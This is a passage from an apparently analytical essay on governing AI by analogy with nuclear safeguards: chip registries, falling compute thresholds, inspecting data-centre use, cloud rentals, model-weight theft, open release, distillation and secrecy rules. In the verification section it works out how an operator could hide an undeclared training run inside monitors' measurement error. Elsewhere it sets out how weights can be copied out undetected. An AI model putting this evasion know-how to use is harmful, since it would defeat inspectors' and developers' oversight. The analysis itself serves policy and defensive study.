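Belfield proposes matching reports from seller and buyer, and thinks a registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The registry would record every transfer, and if a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Each company would therefore have a reason to check its customers. Reports from these six companies would not cover chips that Chinese firms design and make in China, so a treaty that included China would also need reports from Chinese manufacturers.

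The opening stock would be the hardest figure to establish. Companies sold large numbers of chips before anyone proposed to register them, and some have changed hands since. A state could leave part of its stock out of its first declaration, and its accounts would then balance every year without those chips. Nuclear accounts have the same weakness, which is one reason the IAEA also searches for undeclared material.

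### How many chips are missing now

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling provides some evidence, though poor, of how well governments can keep track of them. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments had found relatively little diversion. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cited reports of large-scale smuggling as a reason to doubt that anyone can control chips.

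In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all the chips were H100s, 140,000 would be enough for four simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each, while 10,000 would not be enough for one. The IAEA would regard a stock of nuclear material as unverified if estimates of its size varied more than tenfold.

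Nobody has yet tried to keep a full account of AI chips, so these figures do not show that counting them is impossible. Export controls stop at the sale, after which officials depend on tips, trade data and occasional visits. A registry with random inspections would track chips much better, but it would need the cooperation of many countries that chips pass through.

### Why a chip is closer to a centrifuge

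The comparison with fuel assemblies works for counting, but inspectors care about a fuel assembly because of the material inside. Plutonium taken from used fuel to build a bomb ends up in the bomb. Training a model uses electricity and time, but the same chips can then be used to train another.

Belfield compares AI training with uranium enrichment and treats chips as the equivalent of uranium, the scarce input that governments can control. The comparison is helpful, but chips seem more like the centrifuges. Both are durable machines that process something else. Counting either shows how fast the owner could produce something dangerous, but not how much they have produced.

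A training run can rarely use a chip's full speed. At 40 per cent of the maximum, a common assumption, one H100 performs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in a year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore takes about 80 chip-years, such as 80 chips for a year or about 1,000 for a month. An inspector who accounts for every chip still does not know which of these runs has happened.

At an enrichment plant, the IAEA solves this problem by measuring the uranium that goes in and comes out. That method does not work at a data centre, where data go in and model weights come out. Both can be copied without using up the original, so the amounts going in and out need not match.

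Chips also age differently from plutonium, which remains usable in storage for decades. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon becomes uncompetitive, so a country that loses access to new ones falls behind. That is a good argument if the aim is to control who leads the field, but it is weaker if the aim is to stop anyone from reaching a particular dangerous capability, because a working H100 performs as many operations in its fifth year as in its first.

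### A limit that shrinks

The IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium may be too high, but the physics behind it does not change from year to year. The equivalent threshold for chips keeps falling because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

One draft agreement on superintelligence sets a limit of 16 H100s. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training.

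- At 40 per cent utilisation, sixteen H100s perform 16 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.
- A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 158 million seconds, or 1,828 days, which is five years.
- If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, then after three years the same capability takes 27 times less, or 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.
- The sixteen chips can then finish in about 68 days.

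A five-year wait would discourage almost anyone, but 68 days is shorter than many training runs at large companies. An inspector would find the same sixteen chips in the same rack in either case. An 8-bit number format, which the H100 handles about twice as fast, could roughly halve both times.

The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies that range to the sixteen chips. The current rate may be different.

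| Time for the compute needed to halve | Reduction each year | Time on sixteen H100s after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 308 days |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 81 days |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 68 days |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 12 days |

Even at the slowest rate of progress, the wait falls from five years to ten months. With threefold annual progress, negotiators would have to cut the limit from sixteen chips to about 0.6 of a chip to keep the wait at five years. At that rate, the dangerous number of chips falls by a factor of eight in less than two years. The dispute over whether a significant quantity of plutonium should be 8 kilograms or 1, also a factor of eight, has lasted three decades.

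A larger limit lasts longer but would still have to fall over time. A limit of 32,500 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, would have to drop to about 1,200 after three years and 134 after five. Inspectors who could easily find 32,500 chips might well miss 134.

Negotiators would also face pressure to raise the limit. The compute used for the largest training runs has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. At that rate, a regulator who wanted to inspect only the leading developers would have to raise a compute threshold 64-fold in three years. The same threshold could not also prevent a particular capability for long, because that would require lowering it 27-fold over the same period.

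Some developers fine-tune an existing model, adapting it with further training, instead of training one from scratch. Ansari notes that this typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute. Anyone who already has the weights of a capable model may therefore need very few chips to make it dangerous in a new way. A limit on chips is best understood as a way to delay a dangerous capability, and the delay is longest when nobody has published a model close to that capability.

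### Checking what chips are doing

A treaty that allowed some training and banned other training would need a way to verify how chips are used. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, say inspectors would have to check both that declared uses are genuine and within the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Their proposals cover the use of thousands of chips for several months, which is far more than a cluster of sixteen chips.

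The developer would first declare each large workload, including the code, the data and the number of chips. To let inspectors test the declaration, the developer could save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, repeat that part of the training on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches. The developer would have to keep the data, and because the model may be worth billions of dollars, both sides would have to agree on the security of the computers.

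Repeating parts of a declared run does not rule out an undeclared one on the same chips. To rule that out, inspectors need something like a material balance for computing time. They would estimate from power use how much work the chips had done, then subtract the declared workloads to see what was left over. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests tamper-detecting power meters and monitors for the traffic between chips, which operators could add to existing data centres. These devices would show how hard the chips were working and how much data passed between them, but not what they were calculating.

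Inspectors would find it much harder to account for the work chips do than for the chips themselves. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can estimate their total work to within 2 per cent. Over a month, 2 per cent is 144,000 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. An operator could hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within that margin by spreading it over five months, or over about two weeks at a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors can count chips as they count fuel assemblies, but measuring the chips' work is like measuring plutonium in solution, where the error also grows with the size of the plant.

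Software can help by recognising AI training from data on power, network traffic and processor activity. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, it was 95 per cent accurate across ten kinds of model. At that rate, it would misclassify about 500 jobs a month in a data centre that runs 10,000. The users in those tests cooperated, and researchers have not systematically tried the method on people who disguise their work. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from weather modelling or financial calculations, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise a false alarm.

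A meter on the chip itself would be more precise. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's control software. One alternative would put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip, and to erase its secret keys if anyone opened the case. Another would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip that would each stop working without a fresh licence. Nobody has built a working version of either design.

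Ansari used published research to rate the readiness of 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. The table lists the ratings that matter most for counting chips and checking their use.

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visiting data centres | Usable now |
| Analysis of trade data | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for finding large sites, near-term for identifying AI training |
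| Software that recognises training | Usable now with a cooperative operator, near-term with one who may cheat |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Checking location by signal delay | Near-term, using software |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research |
| Proof that a declared training run took place | Needs research |
| Chips that run only if several governments approve | Speculative |

The methods for counting chips are mostly near the top of this table, and those for verifying use in a country that may cheat are near the bottom. Ansari reports an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chipmakers started now, they would finish between 2032 and 2034, uncomfortably close to when Ansari thinks chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough to impose the mechanisms. Estimates from experts cited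 by the UN Scientific Advisory Board vary even more widely, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

Ansari proposes holding the meters to the standard the IAEA applies to its seals, which a state may be able to break but not without leaving evidence. A government laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. The standard is therefore sensible for large clusters, but much less reassuring for a limit of sixteen chips, since a laboratory that can alter one chip can probably alter sixteen.

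People may be easier to monitor than machines in the meantime. A large secret training run needs researchers, engineers, managers and data-centre staff, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues therefore include protected whistleblower channels, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six layers of verification. Governments could set these up quickly, though how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Intelligence has also been essential to nuclear inspections. Baker found that tips from intelligence agencies had led the IAEA to most of the secret facilities it investigated in Syria, North Korea and Iran.

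### Using chips in another country

Unlike plutonium, which is useful only to someone who has it, a chip is useful to anyone with an internet connection and an account at the data centre that houses it. A company can train a model on chips that it has never owned, in a country where it has no staff.

American export controls stopped Chinese AI developers from importing Nvidia's best chips, so they got around the controls by renting time on those chips in data centres abroad. Ansari notes that US regulators have tried to close this gap by proposing rules to restrict cloud services that would give blocked buyers equivalent computing power.

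A chip balance would not have detected the rentals. Every rented chip could have been registered, in the right building and with the right owner, so none would have been missing. The IAEA doesn't have this problem, because a state can't use plutonium stored in another country without moving it.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can evade checks based on chip location or shipment tracing by renting computing capacity abroad. A treaty that limited the number of chips in China would have little effect if Chinese companies could rent an equal number elsewhere.

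To restrict such rentals, officials have to know who the customers are. Ansari compares this with the checks that banks make on their clients, and rates it as near-term. A cloud company can easily check its own customers, but a customer can split its work among several companies or hire an intermediary, so the companies would have to share information across borders. These rules are more like the chemical weapons treaty's reports on buyers and declared purposes than the IAEA's accounts. They depend on a registry of chips, because officials cannot ask who is using a data centre they do not know about.

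### The argument over the nuclear model

Belfield proposes copying the nuclear system fairly closely. Like the IAEA, an International AI Agency would set safety standards and monitor compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's role in nuclear exports, countries that did not meet the agency's standards could not import large quantities of advanced chips. Governments would have a reason to join because they want the chips. The agreement would also offer China a way to regain access, which the present export controls do not.

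Belfield acknowledges that the plan assumes AI progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of compute in visible, expensive facilities. The case for it becomes much weaker if developers find much more efficient methods or learn to train the largest models on scattered chips. The plan also repeats the NPT's division between countries that are allowed to have a technology and countries that are not, which many governments already resent.

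Baker's case is about verification rather than institutions. In a 2023 review of nuclear arms control, Baker found that the strongest inspection systems had no known major failures, while earlier and weaker ones had several. Nuclear negotiators had already dealt with most of the likely objections to chip inspections, such as the cost and the risk to secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear missiles were. Baker thinks inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. Two preparations are essential: ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets, and an early, incomplete system that governments can strengthen later.

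This looks a little optimistic given Iran's record since then. Inspections there depended on Iran's consent and stopped when the bombing began. But this objection is about politics and war, and would apply to any kind of inspection.

The commentary in AI Frontiers, an online magazine, rejects the nuclear model for three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas nuclear technology has few important uses besides weapons and electricity. Second, governments cannot withhold any ingredient of AI the way they can withhold plutonium, because chips leak across borders, other countries will learn to make them, and better software reduces the number needed. Third, the value of AI increases gradually, while a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. The commentary instead favors building on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International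 Civil Aviation Organization.

The first objection is serious for rules about how chips are used, but less serious for counting them. Inspectors can count general-purpose machines as easily as specialised ones if they don't need to know what the machines are for. The second objection is only partly right. Export controls have leaked, but there would be little reason to smuggle Nvidia's chips into China if Chinese factories could easily replace them. The point about better software is the most damaging, as the calculation for sixteen chips shows.

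The third objection is correct about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exists to stop countries from getting their first bomb. No first chip makes a country dangerous, so there is no natural place to draw the line. But the limits the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on for long-range missiles offer another nuclear precedent. Both countries already had thousands of weapons, and each additional missile added a little to their strength, so they agreed on totals. Inspectors then counted numbered, durable items at declared bases, and Baker found no widely accepted case in which either side had tried to keep forces far above the limits of a ratified treaty with verification. Large stocks of AI chips look more like those missiles than like a first bomb, although sixteen chips can come to do work that once took four hundred, which never happened with missiles.

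## Model weights and technical knowledge

A chip stolen from a data centre leaves an empty slot in the rack, but someone who steals model weights takes only an identical copy, and the owner still has the original. Material accountancy can't detect such a theft, because an inspector detects diversion by finding less than the books show.

### A balance that always closes

Suppose a treaty required developers to keep accounts of their weights, counting each authorised copy as one item. A company starts the year with four copies of a model, makes two more for new data centres and deletes one, so it should have five. An inspector can easily verify this with a standard calculation that turns each file into a short digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. The inspector finds five files with the right fingerprint, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero.

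Now suppose that an employee copied the file to a portable drive in March and sold it. The inspector still finds five files and a MUF of zero. Measurement error can hide a small loss at a plutonium plant, but the count of weight files is exact and still does not reveal the theft.

The inspector could discover the theft from the files alone only by finding the sixth copy, which could be anywhere. The IAEA has the same problem with undeclared uranium, but uranium leaves traces that inspectors can collect with a cloth. An encrypted file looks like random data, and a thief can give the copy a new fingerprint by changing one unimportant number.

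Accounts of authorised copies would still be worth keeping, because a security team needs to know how many places it has to guard. A log of everyone who opened or copied the file might also help to identify a thief later. But such a log records what people did, and its value depends on whether the thief could bypass it.

### How far weights resemble a seed culture

Model weights are more like a culture of microbes than like plutonium, because a small sample of a culture can grow into a large stock, and someone could take a few drops without visibly changing the vial. Weights are in some ways even harder to contain, because a copied file is exact and lasts as long as someone maintains it, whereas a culture can die in transit or change over many generations.

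The comparison is weaker on size and equipment. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts the file at about 5.6 terabytes in a common 16-bit format, or 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter. Even the larger version fits on a few portable drives, so its size would not stop an employee from carrying it out of the building, but it does slow down a thief who has to send the file over a network.

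| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy 1.4 terabytes | Time to copy 5.6 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 31 hours | 5 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 13 days | 52 days |

A large stolen model is of little use to a thief with an ordinary laptop, because running it takes chips with enough memory to hold the weights. Bacteria, by contrast, grow in a warm flask of nutrients. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the smaller version of K3.1 Pro fills 18 of them and the larger version fills 70. The model needs more memory while it runs. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in 2025. People can get by with less if they accept slow answers, and they can rent chips instead of buying them.

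Limits on chips could therefore restrict what people do with stolen weights, provided the limits account for memory. The draft treaty would let owners keep clusters of fewer than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, and it measures a cluster by its arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more memory, at 141 gigabytes. Twelve H200s would count as 12 H100-equivalents, yet they could hold the 1.4-terabyte version of K3.1 Pro and have memory left over. A limit designed to prevent training may thus do little to stop people from running an existing model.

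Weights also have no equivalent of a significant quantity. A larger stock of anthrax can hurt more people, but ten copies of a model on one server do no more work than one, because the amount of work depends on the chips. The only meaningful threshold for the file itself is a single copy, which every legitimate user also needs.

### What guarding a file can do

Since a theft would not show up in the accounts, the owner has to prevent it. A company can keep few copies, encrypt them in storage and let very few employees near the machines that hold the decrypted file. It can also limit how fast data leave those machines, as Anthropic began to do in May 2025. The limit works because answers are much smaller than weights. A connection of 10 megabits a second could send text to about 3,000 users at once, at 400 characters a second each, but a thief would need 13 days to copy even the smaller version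 of K3.1 Pro over it, which would give the security team that long to notice.

The protection this gives depends on who is attacking. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking and bribing staff. They thought that companies could stop most criminals, but that keeping out the most capable states would take security that did not yet exist.

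People who have permission to use model weights can also leak them. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public forum.

Locks and encryption protect a company's model weights from thieves, but IAEA safeguards are designed to check the owner. These security measures would not stop a government from giving the company's weights to its own army. Copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

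### The American export rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department tried to impose export controls on model weights. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion covered the weights of any unpublished model that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and certain allied countries.

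The department never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the whole framework. It objected that the rule would burden American companies and offend the dozens of countries that the framework put in a second tier. Those objections were mostly about the framework's limits on chip exports, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about whether a control on weights would have worked.

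The rule's design was also flawed. It exempted published weights and unpublished models less powerful than the best published one. Both exemptions made sense, because there is little point in restricting something that foreigners can download or easily replace. But exempting published weights meant that a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could publish them without one.

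The threshold was also hard to check. An inspector with the model file can count its parameters but can't tell how many operations went into training them, so officials would have had to rely on the developer's records. The threshold would also have become outdated, like a limit on chips. If researchers cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a developer could match a 10²⁶-FLOP model two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the threshold.

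### Open release

In early November 2026 Moonshot put the weights of K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, so that people could run the model independently (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model was close to the best that anyone could buy. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7 per cent on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, slightly below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4 per cent) and well above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2 per cent) (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

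Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can ban a customer, repair a faulty safeguard or switch the model off. Moonshot, which publishes its weights, can do these things for customers of its own service but not for people who run downloaded copies. In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Even if inspectors could find and remove those chips, the published weights would keep working on other people's machines.

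Open release is usually a lawful business decision. AI Frontiers points out that trained models are software, and that companies have commercial reasons to make them widely available. Users also benefit from being able to adapt an open model and keep their data on their own computers. To keep a model under control, a treaty would therefore have to forbid its owner to publish it, and apply before the first upload. Nearly every capable country would also need to join, because one developer outside the treaty can supply everybody.

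AI Frontiers adds that if open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, governments will have less reason to stockpile restricted chips. That may be true of training chips. It is less convincing for the chips that run the models, since a government that wants to run a million copies of K3.1 Pro needs a lot of chips.

### Distillation

A rival can also copy much of what a model can do without seeing its weights. In distillation, someone sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate its answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500. They spent less than $100 on computing to train a small version of LLaMA on them. In the team's own blind comparison, the small model did about as well as OpenAI's at following everyday instructions.

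A limit on outgoing data does not prevent this, because the company has to send out the answers it sells. A million answers of 4,000 characters each total 4 gigabytes, which would pass through the 10-megabit connection in less than an hour.

Distillation copies a model imperfectly. The weaker model learns only from the questions somebody thought to ask, and matching a frontier model on hard problems takes far more than 52,000 examples. The rival also needs a decent model to start with and the chips to train it. But distillation can greatly reduce the cost of catching up, and it undermines rules that classify models by training compute. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check whether developers have used distillation to get around a compute threshold.

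A company can forbid distillation in its terms of use and look for suspicious customers, such as a group of new accounts that send thousands of similar questions. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of the Chinese developer DeepSeek distilling its models. Like a DNA supplier, the company has to judge who the customer is and whether the requests make sense, but a patient rival with many accounts can make its questions look ordinary.

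### Secrets from birth

Model weights are at least a file stored on particular machines, whereas knowledge can be in a published paper, private notes or someone's memory. Governments have been trying to control the most dangerous kinds of knowledge since 1945.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, is the most ambitious attempt to control technical knowledge. Its category of Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of nuclear-explosive material and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 2001 the Department of Energy applied the Act to privately developed information about enriching uranium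 with lasers, a process invented by an Australian company, Silex Systems.

The Act defines the secret by its subject but uses purpose to set the punishment, with the heaviest penalties for people who reveal the data intending to harm the United States or help another country. The government can also ask a court to stop a publication, and it does not have to prove bad intent to do so.

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the freelance journalist who wrote it, had no security clearance and had relied on public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government argued that the article was still secret because Morland had put scattered facts together in a way that nobody had published. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication.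 He reasoned that a mistaken delay would harm free speech, while a mistaken publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

The ban lasted six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information, written by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had studied the subject as a hobby. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article in November. No appeals court ever decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

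An outsider worked out the main idea without stealing any documents, but this happened 27 years after the first American test of a hydrogen bomb. Keeping the secret that long was a considerable achievement. Publication also did less damage than the government had feared, probably mainly because readers of the article still had no plutonium. Nuclear secrecy could withstand some leaks because building a bomb also required scarce material. Knowledge about AI has a similar second barrier only where using it takes a large number of chips.

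### Research under the weapons treaties

None of the three weapons treaties makes any knowledge secret. They all encourage members to share science for peaceful ends and forbid at least some members from helping others acquire the banned weapons.

| | Peaceful research | Research towards a weapon | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT and IAEA | Free, and members promise to exchange information | Article II bans manufacture and seeking help with it; research is not mentioned | Nuclear material, and some fuel research in states with an Additional Protocol |
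| Chemical Weapons Convention | Named as a permitted purpose | The ban on development applies | Laboratories that make more than 100 g a year of the most restricted chemicals |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Free, and members promise to exchange information | The ban names development but not research | Nothing routinely |

Under the treaties, whether someone may share knowledge depends on the purpose. A chemistry professor may teach foreign students how nerve agents affect the body so that they can treat victims, but may not advise a foreign army on making a nerve agent, although much of the chemistry is the same. The IAEA mostly monitors nuclear material rather than knowledge, and its authority to investigate weapon design is disputed.

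The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has the widest gap, because it does not ban research and no inspector checks whether research has turned into development. One reason to leave research out is that doctors have to study dangerous microbes to treat the diseases they cause. Another is that a ban on certain experiments would be hard to check in thousands of ordinary laboratories.

Governments have sometimes tried to fill the gap with export controls. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain a licence before sending an American journal a paper on how bird flu might spread between mammals. Fouchier applied under protest, received the licence and published. A government can therefore treat a manuscript as a controlled export, but it is unclear what the licence achieved, because the paper was available everywhere a few months later.

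Exempting research from a treaty would probably do more harm in AI than in biology. A biologist who learns how a microbe infects people still has to grow a stock and find a way to spread it. In AI, a training run meant to test a new method can leave behind weights that somebody can use at once. This is one reason some proposed treaties, including the draft from If Anyone Builds It, would restrict research as well as training.

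### The cryptography findings of 2026

Banks, governments and messaging services protect data with encryption, which relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. In 2026, AI models began to make progress on some of those problems. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government about this progress. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The government kept the matter private for months, and intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

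On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption. These newer methods use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

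The joint statement did not mention a pause. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei also reports that the government asked for a pause, but thinks it is unclear whether all the companies agreed.

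The same sources said the NSA was considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry might need a security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency might see any significant finding first. One source said some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose access to it, which would be much like the "born secret" rule. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. In the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and failed.

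*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing research into weaknesses in encryption. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Turing Award winner, accepts that researchers should be careful about when and how they disclose a weakness, because the people who run vulnerable systems need time to repair them. But people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so she argues that fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure of what is safe. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries "within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories".

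Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses, but her argument does not depend on that. Two American companies separately found weaknesses within a few months of each other, which suggests that others could too. A source quoted by Geo News said some estimates put Chinese AI models only about 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

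Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that code-breaking is a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. That is a fair argument for keeping the details of an attack secret, but a weaker one for a pause, which also stops American researchers from finding out what else is vulnerable.

Secrecy in this case only has to last until people have replaced the weak encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after their statement, and most other organisations will probably take longer. A rival 90 days behind and looking in the same place might find the weaknesses before then. The warning also makes the search easier, because readers learn that the weaknesses exist and roughly where they are not. Even a few months of secrecy are valuable if people use them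 to repair their systems, but they do not protect messages that a spy has already recorded and can decrypt later.

### Purpose, conduct or secrecy

The history of nuclear secrecy, the treaties and the cryptography findings all support the view that governments can control knowledge only by restricting what people intend, what they do or what they tell each other.

1. An inspector can count only things that are missing from one place when somebody takes them to another. Knowledge, like a file, stays where it was.
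2. A list has to describe its entries. A precise description of a dangerous idea gives the idea away, so a public list can name only broad subjects, as the Atomic Energy Act does.
3. A broad subject such as cryptography or machine learning includes a great deal of useful work, so a government can't simply ban it all.
4. The government therefore has to keep the knowledge from spreading, restrict particular acts such as publishing or running an experiment, or forbid people to use it for harm.

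The argument is mostly right, but it overlooks that some knowledge takes a lot of compute to acquire. If researchers can learn how a very large model behaves only by training one, then limiting chips, which inspectors can count, also slows what they learn. Ansari cites earlier work on the same contrast, in which compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that models, data and algorithms are not. Limiting chips works only for knowledge that needs large experiments. Researchers can test many ideas on small models, and a mathematical proof may need hardly any chips once somebody has found it.

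The argument also leaves out that knowledge can sometimes be made harmless. Once every bank has changed its encryption, a method for breaking the old kind is useful mainly against old messages. This is often the best answer when it is available, but no equivalent update would protect people from nerve agents.

Secrecy works best for facts that outsiders cannot work out, such as nuclear test results or a company's private code, but it works badly for anything that a clever person or a good AI model can derive from public knowledge. Hansen showed this for part of the hydrogen bomb, and the two AI companies may have shown it again for cryptography.

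Rules about conduct are easier to enforce than rules about purpose, because regulators can see an act, such as publishing a file, but not the intention behind it. VandeHei reports that the US government has already rejected or pulled back several models before their release. But conduct rules also restrict people who mean no harm. Purpose rules avoid this, though enforcement under them often comes too late.

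### What Moonshot removed from training

Before publishing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data to try to keep the release from extending what freely available models could do. People can still read the material, so this kind of secrecy applies only to the model.

Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test in which a model has to exploit real software flaws. Constantin reports the scores.

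| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the earlier model | 33.3 per cent |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5 per cent |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 per cent |

Removing the hacking material doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the model still gained 47.7 percentage points over K3, compared with the 57.2 it would have gained otherwise, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

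This may be partly because Moonshot started late. According to its announcement on the Kimi website, K3.1 Pro is the earlier K3 model with much more training on top, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned. Probably the more important reason is that hacking is largely ordinary programming. A model that learns to repair faults in software also learns to find them. Similarly, Urbina's drug-discovery software had generated the structure of the nerve agent VX, although VX was not in its training data.

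Removing training data may work better for knowledge that a model can't derive. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch without texts about dangerous biology. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also still lacked the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on it, which is encouraging for open release because anyone with the weights can try such training. But the models could use the missing information if a user included it in a question. The models were also small, and a much more capable one might deduce more of what was removed.

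A purpose rule would have helped little with K3.1 Pro. Moonshot published a general coding assistant for peaceful use, and defenders need to find flaws in software just as attackers do. Even the version without the cuts would probably have passed a test of type and quantity. Someone who used it to attack a hospital would commit a crime, but the police would deal with that person after the attack.

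A rule about conduct looks more promising. A government could require developers to test a model for hacking ability and reduce that ability before publishing the weights. Inspectors could download the file and repeat the test without judging what anyone at Moonshot intended, but the result would matter only if they did this before publication. The rule would also have to cover other developers, because Moonshot's figures indicate that anyone can already download a DeepSeek model that is better at hacking than K3.1 Pro.

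## Prohibiting AI development by purpose, by threshold or by both

The general-purpose criterion would probably have let Moonshot publish K3.1 Pro, but it has worked well against poisons that nobody had thought to list. That could make it useful for AI, which changes faster than chemistry. An AI version might forbid anyone to develop, hold or use an AI system except for permitted purposes, and require the type of system and the amount of compute to fit the purpose.

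1. Harmful and harmless AI work share chips and code, so a law that banned the equipment would ban the useful work too.
2. Lists of dangerous techniques and compute thresholds go out of date.
3. What makes some of the work harmful is the end that somebody has in mind.
4. The law should therefore name the forbidden ends and leave other work alone.

### Testing the case for a purpose rule

Harmful and harmless work overlap, as hacking and ordinary programming do. Because of this overlap, lawmakers can't ban chips outright, but inspectors could still count them, as they count uranium. The overlap is also smaller for the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford, than for everyday programming.

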